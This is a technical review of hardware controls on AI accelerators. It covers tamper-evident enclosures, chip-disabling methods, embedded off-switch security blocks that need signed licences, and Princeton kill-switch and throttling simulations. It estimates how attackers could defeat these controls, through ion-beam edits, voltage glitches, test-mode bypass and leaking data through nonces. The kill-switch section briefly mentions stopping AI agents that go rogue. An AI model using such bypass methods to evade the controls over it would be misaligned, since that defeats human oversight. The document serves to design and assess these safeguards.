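| PUF-based | Destroys the ability to recreate the key | No | Checking may take seconds, and losing the key may not stop the accelerator |

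Smith and Weingart did not rely on tamper evidence alone because they feared that an attacker could open, alter and reassemble a device well enough to fool trained analysts. Treaty inspectors would be more skilled and motivated than a typical bank's staff, but careful reassembly could still fool them. Petrie and Aarne cite reports that even some Cold War seals can be broken.

Petrie and Aarne nevertheless recommend starting with a tamper-evident enclosure, which they estimate would take 2 to 10 person-years to develop. They argue that an owner would struggle to alter a large share of a data centre's accelerators without being detected, especially if cameras backed up the seals. A tamper-evident enclosure is a sensible first step for verification, but not for enforcement.

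A physically unclonable function (PUF) needs no battery, but its slow response may let an attacker act before the device detects the tampering. For tampering to disable an accelerator, designers would have to encrypt something the chip needs to run, such as its firmware. One leaked, unencrypted copy of that firmware could then unlock every device. An attacker might also read the key from the device's wires while the device is using it. PUFs are therefore more useful as an addition to active sensors than as a replacement for them.

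### Disabling the accelerator

Erasing the keys is enough to make a bank's card useless. An accelerator can multiply matrices without any secret, so erasing its keys would protect encrypted model weights and stop it from signing reports, but would not stop someone from training a model on it. Enforcement therefore requires damage to the chip itself. Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to do this:

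- **Antifuses.** Designers would embed thousands or millions of these one-way switches in the chip, so that parts such as its multiplication circuits stop working once the switches are set. Reading antifuses, as IOActive did on the RP2350, wouldn't revive the chip, but reversing them might. Petrie and colleagues ask whether an automated ion beam could do so quickly. The method also requires a new chip design.
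- **Overvoltage.** Capacitors charge during normal operation and discharge into critical circuits after an intrusion. This doesn't require changes to the accelerator's die, so it could suit existing designs.
- **Reactive material.** A small electrical pulse ignites nanothermite, which burns hot enough to destroy the chip. Manufacturers could add it during packaging, and the destruction would be obvious. But it complicates manufacturing and could be a safety hazard.

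Overvoltage looks most practical for an early device, and antifuses for a later one whose maker is willing to redesign the chip. Either way, the energy source has to be inside the enclosure, and the device has to respond before an attacker can disconnect that source.

### False alarms and deliberate triggers

Cold storage or a badly handled battery change could accidentally trigger a 4758's tamper sensors and erase the card. Smith and Weingart designed a way to revive such cards, but IBM's support team decided not to offer it, because nobody could reliably distinguish an accidentally erased card from one that an attacker had rebuilt.

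Operators of AI accelerators could afford occasional false alarms. If one device in 1,000 had a false alarm each year, a cluster of 100,000 would lose 100 accelerators, worth $3 million. But a saboteur who took over the cooling system and deliberately pushed every enclosure past its temperature limit could destroy the entire cluster, worth $3 billion.

The 1999 design partly addresses this problem. The card stops working above its operating temperature limit until it cools down, and treats heat as tampering only above its higher storage limit. An accelerator could likewise pause when it overheats, which would also stop it from producing most of its heat. It would then disable itself permanently only if the mesh broke or if conditions became so extreme that the sensors or the disablement mechanism might soon fail. The second trigger is necessary because an attacker could otherwise use heat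 or cold to make the protection fail before opening the enclosure.

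## Embedded off-switches

An attacker who gets an accelerator out of its enclosure undamaged has a working chip. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposed an accelerator that would still need permission to compute. Thousands of small "security blocks" sit among the chip's ordinary circuits, rather than in a separate co-processor. Each block controls some essential logic, a small part that the chip needs to produce correct results, such as an adder or a switch that sends data left or right depending on the first bit of an address.

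### One block's cycle

Petrie's earlier firmware design also used licences that run out, but it had one check per chip. Here each block makes its own check:

1. The block starts with a usage allowance of zero whenever the chip powers on.
2. A random number generator inside the block produces a 128-bit nonce, a number meant to be used only once.
3. Other circuits on the chip collect the nonces and send them, probably through the owner, to an authoriser such as a regulator or a group of governments.
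4. If the authoriser approves, it signs each nonce with a private key and returns the signatures as licences.
5. The block checks its licence against the current nonce and a public key wired into the circuit. A valid licence adds a fixed amount to the allowance.
6. The block subtracts one for each operation it permits. At zero, it halts the essential logic until it receives another licence.

Nobody has to trust the circuits that carry the messages, because an altered nonce or licence fails the check. The block stores no secret, so an attacker gains nothing by imaging its memory or measuring its power use. Wiring in the public key stops an owner from replacing it, but also stops the authoriser from replacing it if someone steals the matching private key. Petrie suggests requiring several parties to cooperate in signing, and using different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage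 from a theft.

### The size of a block

The circuit that checks signatures takes up most of the block. Petrie uses ECDSA, a standard signature method based on elliptic curves, and allows about 9,000 logic gates for it. A random number generator can be built with as few as 70 transistors. At four transistors per gate, 9,000 gates need 36,000 transistors, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

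The gate count comes from *A Hardware Processor Supporting Elliptic Curve Cryptography for Less than 9 kGEs* (Wenger and Hutter, 2011), which uses a 163-bit curve. This is weaker than the 256-bit curves common today, and anyone who broke the authoriser's key could forge licences for every chip that accepts it. Wenger, Feldhofer and Felber (2010) needed 11,686 gates for a 192-bit curve, which would raise the share to about 0.6%. Their processor ran ECDSA in 1.377 million clock cycles, or about 14 milliseconds at 100 MHz, which is fast enough for a licence that lasts hours.

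Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors per block leaves little room for glitch detectors and side-channel protection. The concern about glitch detectors is fair, but side channels matter less in Petrie's main design because checking a signature involves no secret. Even if these additions quadrupled the size of each block, 10,000 blocks would take up 2% of an H100.

### The chance of a repeated nonce

An owner could reuse an old licence if a block produced the same nonce again. Petrie estimates the chance at about 10⁻²⁵, based on 36 trillion earlier licences. But his stated inputs give only a tenth as many licences:

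1,000 blocks per chip × 1 million chips × 2 licences per day × 1,825 days ≈ 3.65 × 10¹².

The printed figure would be right for 10,000 blocks per chip. The chance that a new nonce matches an old one is 3.65 × 10¹² divided by the 2¹²⁸ possible nonces, or about 10⁻²⁶. Even if all those blocks produced a new nonce every second for five years, the chance of any match with the old licences would be about two in a billion.

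A faulty random number generator is a much greater risk than a nonce repeating by chance. If an attacker could use heat or a disturbed voltage to make the generator repeat a nonce, one old licence would keep working. Petrie suggests combining several sources of randomness, so that the nonce stays unpredictable as long as one independent source does.

With the same inputs, the authoriser would have to sign about 23,000 nonces per second. That would take about 300 of Myst's smart-card boards, each of which produced 77 signatures per second.

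### Thousands of locks and no voter

Petrie's blocks each control a different part of the chip, and nothing compares their outputs, unlike in designs where processors vote. If a block has no valid licence, its part of the chip stops and the overall computation goes wrong. An attacker therefore can't unlock the chip by taking over a single voter or output wire.

Petrie says in one place that an attacker must defeat every block and in another that they must defeat the majority. The number needed depends on whether software can avoid the halted parts of the chip. Chip makers already sell accelerators with some faulty cores switched off, so part of a chip might be enough for an attacker. An attacker could also look for calculations that pass through no block. To prevent this, Petrie wants auditors to check that several blocks control every path through the chip.

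If attacks on different blocks succeed independently with probability *p*, the chance of defeating *n* blocks is *p*^*n*.

| Chance of defeating one block | 100 blocks | 1,000 blocks | 10,000 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The formula suits attacks in which one mistake ruins the chip, such as editing circuits with an ion beam. Petrie proposes putting the security transistors beside the essential logic so that a careless edit destroys both. He adds that the features of the most advanced chips are smaller than most ion-beam tools can resolve.

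The main adversary Petrie considers is a secret billion-dollar project to unlock at least 10,000 chips, which could spend up to $100,000 per chip. If an edit takes ten minutes and ion-beam time costs $400–600 an hour, the rate Keysight gave for the RP2350 attack, editing 1,000 blocks would cost $67,000–100,000 per chip. The project could just afford that if every edit worked. Editing 10,000 blocks would cost $670,000–1 million per chip, far more than an accelerator is worth.

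The formula overestimates the difficulty of attacks that someone can repeat without damaging the chip. A voltage glitch, for example, can reach every block at once. Suppose that each glitch has a 0.1% chance of unlocking any given block, and that unlocked blocks stay unlocked while the attacker continues. Unlocking one block would take 1,000 attempts on average, but unlocking all 10,000 would take only about 9,800, or 16 minutes at ten attempts per second.

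Petrie's countermeasures deal with much of this problem. Blocks would make their checks at random times, so that a single glitch could not be timed to hit them all. They could also contain glitch detectors that reset the allowance to zero, so a later glitch would lock blocks that an earlier one had unlocked. After a false alarm, the owner would then need a new licence rather than a new chip. But the RP2350's detectors missed some glitches, and nobody has tested detectors spread across a working accelerator.

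Adding more blocks doesn't protect against common-cause failures. If all the blocks use the same circuit, one logical flaw can defeat them all. An attacker can also defeat them all by stealing the private key or breaking into the service that issues licences. The factory also needs to test each chip. If it used a test mode that skips the licence check, an attacker could use one fault to reactivate that mode and bypass every block.

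### Blocks that work differently

Petrie therefore proposes putting several kinds of block in each chip, with different signature algorithms and physical layouts. Three variants remove something that the main design depends on:

| Variant | How it works | What it guards against | Its own weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No random generator | Combines a block number with a count of used licences, stored in antifuses | A faulty or manipulated generator | Someone could disable the high-voltage supply that writes the count |
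| Symmetric keys | The block and the authoriser share a 256-bit secret key and use the AES-256 cipher | A quantum computer that can break ECDSA | Each block stores a secret that an attacker might read |
| No cryptography | The authoriser proves that it has a copy of the block's long random secret | Flaws in cryptographic algorithms or circuits | Each licence reveals part of the secret |

For the first variant, about 2,000 antifuses per block would be enough for daily licences over five years. The block should check that the count has changed before it adds to the allowance. Otherwise, an attacker could reuse a licence by cutting the high-voltage supply.

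In the variant without cryptography, each block stores 10,000 random bits. A nonce selects 50 of them, and a valid licence must contain their correct values. Petrie assumes monthly licences and allows for about 100 over five years, which would reveal at most 5,000 bits. An attacker who had recorded them all would know about 25 of the 50 bits in a new request and have to guess the rest. That takes up to 2²⁵ guesses, or about a year if the block enforces a one-second delay between guesses.

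However, an attacker could keep requesting new nonces and exploit those that happen to need fewer guesses. If half the secret is known, a guess at a fresh request succeeds with probability 0.75⁵⁰, or about one in 1.8 million, so at one second per attempt the attack takes about 20 days on average. But random requests overlap, so 100 licences would typically reveal only about 3,900 bits, and the attack would take about two years. A larger secret would be a cheap way to slow it further.

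With a mix of variants, a quantum computer or a faulty generator would unlock only some of the blocks, and the rest would still halt the chip. But the chip works only if every kind of block works, as with processors that must all agree, so a bug in one variant could disable legitimate accelerators everywhere.

Random failures are less of a concern. If every block has to work and each has a one-in-a-million chance of failing during the chip's life, 99% of chips with 10,000 blocks will have no such failure. Petrie expects the methods that chip makers already use for other circuits to prevent most design flaws, although he concedes that adding thousands of blocks could complicate the layout.

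### Comparison with a central processor

A central processor can enforce more kinds of rule than Petrie's blocks, which check whether someone has authorised the chip to run but not what it is computing. The blocks suit a licence that expires, but on their own they could not enforce a cap on one training run or a limit on cluster size. Petrie suggests that later versions could restrict a licence to particular model weights or keep a signed record of the chip's work, but he leaves the design to future research. New rules of that kind would probably need new silicon, whereas a guarantee processor could receive them as an update.

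The blocks are also harder to audit than a separate guarantee processor, which can have an open design, as OpenTitan does. Each block is simple, and its design could be published and checked, but an auditor would need the accelerator's whole secret layout to confirm that no computation can bypass the blocks.

Ansari compares three ways to build metering into hardware:

| Design | Main strength | Main weakness | Suggested use |
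|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks spread through the chip | Redundancy | No single tamper-proof boundary | None |
| Central processor in an enclosure | Easier to protect physically | Single point of failure | International verification |
| The accelerator's existing performance counters | Lowest cost | Firmware can reach them, and designers made them for debugging | Domestic regulation with cooperative companies |

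Ansari recommends combining the central processor with the existing counters, and rates embedded off-switches as plausible but lacking a working prototype. This recommendation is reasonable for verification, which mainly needs evidence of what a chip has done. However, it undervalues off-switches for enforcement against a state that has renounced a treaty, because unlocking chips one by one could cost more than the chips are worth.

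The designs could also work together. If an accelerator contained Petrie's blocks and its guarantee processor signed their licences, erasing the processor's keys would stop the accelerator once the current allowance ran out. The enclosure would no longer need to destroy the chip, so a false alarm might be repairable. An attacker who extracted the processor's signing key could still unlock that accelerator, so short licences and a good enclosure would still matter.

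### Who controls the licences

Whoever holds the private key can stop every chip by refusing to sign licences. Ansari warns that this would concentrate power in the few countries that produce advanced chips, above all the United States. He contrasts this arrangement with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which works with the consent of member states and can't switch off their reactors remotely. Companies might also influence a regulator to deny licences to competitors, and an authoritarian government could misuse the system.

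Requiring several governments to sign would reduce these risks. If they produced one joint signature, the blocks would need no extra circuitry. Losing the key would be as serious as misusing it, because the chips would stop permanently. Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups of the key in several countries and issuing licences that last for days so that a broken connection doesn't interrupt work.

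A malicious designer could also abuse the nonces by replacing them with encrypted secrets, which would look just as random. Petrie puts the output at about 10 kilobytes per chip and acknowledges that secure data centres may object to it. With 10,000 blocks per chip, the output would be 160 kilobytes. A cluster of 100,000 such chips that renewed its licences twice a day would send out 32 gigabytes daily, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in about a month.

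Embedded off-switches require the cooperation of the accelerator's designer, since nobody else can add blocks throughout the chip. Reber, writing for NVIDIA, called a hardwired kill switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control". Petrie's design removes the single physical point of failure that Reber objects to, but still relies on a single authority. NVIDIA does not reject all hardware that can stop AI software. *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* (Lacsina, 2026) describes the company's Sentry system, which can quarantine an AI agent within milliseconds. Sentry targets misbehaving software and does not make the chip depend on an outside licence.

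American lawmakers aren't requiring off-switches either. Representative Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered in June 2026, would add chip-security provisions to the annual defence bill. The provisions would not direct the government to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch", or mandate any location check that requires physical changes to hardware.

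### Kill switches in simulation

*Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, a Princeton undergraduate thesis (Forzani, 2026), describes a module that disables or slows a GPU when it receives a signal from a trusted monitor. The module inspects data on its way to memory, at a point hidden from the operating system and the AI model. When it finds a 64-byte command, it checks it with a secret key stored on the chip and uses a counter to reject copies of old commands.

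Forzani wrote the module in RTL, a circuit description that engineers turn into a chip layout, and verified it with two GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU. The module accepted genuine commands and rejected replayed ones. Checking a command took about 1,376 clock cycles, or roughly a microsecond at 1.4 GHz. The module's estimated area was less than a millionth of a GPU's die. On a chip with as many transistors as an H100, that would be about 80,000 transistors, as many as in two of Petrie's blocks.

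These results show that the logic works and is small, but they do not cover manufactured silicon or laser attacks. The module also has a different purpose from Petrie's. Because it waits for a stop command, which the chip's owner could block, it is more useful to an owner who wants to stop a misbehaving model than to a regulator who wants to stop the owner. Forzani also tried hiding the commands in ordinary sentences, but statistical analysis could detect the sentences, and the decoding program looked different from normal AI work.

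A companion thesis, Malek's *The AI Kill Switch* (2026), explored ways to slow a chip without stopping it. Malek used a GPU simulator to find which parts of the memory system to restrict, then wrote RTL for a circuit that limits access to the memory inside each core. Malek and Forzani later wrote *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* with two Princeton colleagues, testing a wider set of restrictions on a simulated NVIDIA A100.

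The best restriction depended on the task. Cutting the A100's shared cache to an eighth of its capacity slowed prompt processing by 80% but answer generation by only 3%. Making the cache respond eight times more slowly had almost exactly the opposite effect. A regulator would therefore need at least two controls. The slowest restriction took about 80,000 cycles to take full effect, which is about 57 microseconds at the A100's clock speed, not the 50 milliseconds stated in the paper.

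The researchers simulated models answering questions rather than being trained, so the results provide little evidence about a cap on training. They also assumed that nobody could alter the chip. If that holds, a gradual slowdown is a gentler response than a shutdown to a late licence or an uncertain threat. It is less effective than a shutdown against a state with a large stock of chips, because 100,000 accelerators slowed by 80% can still do as much work as 20,000 at full speed.
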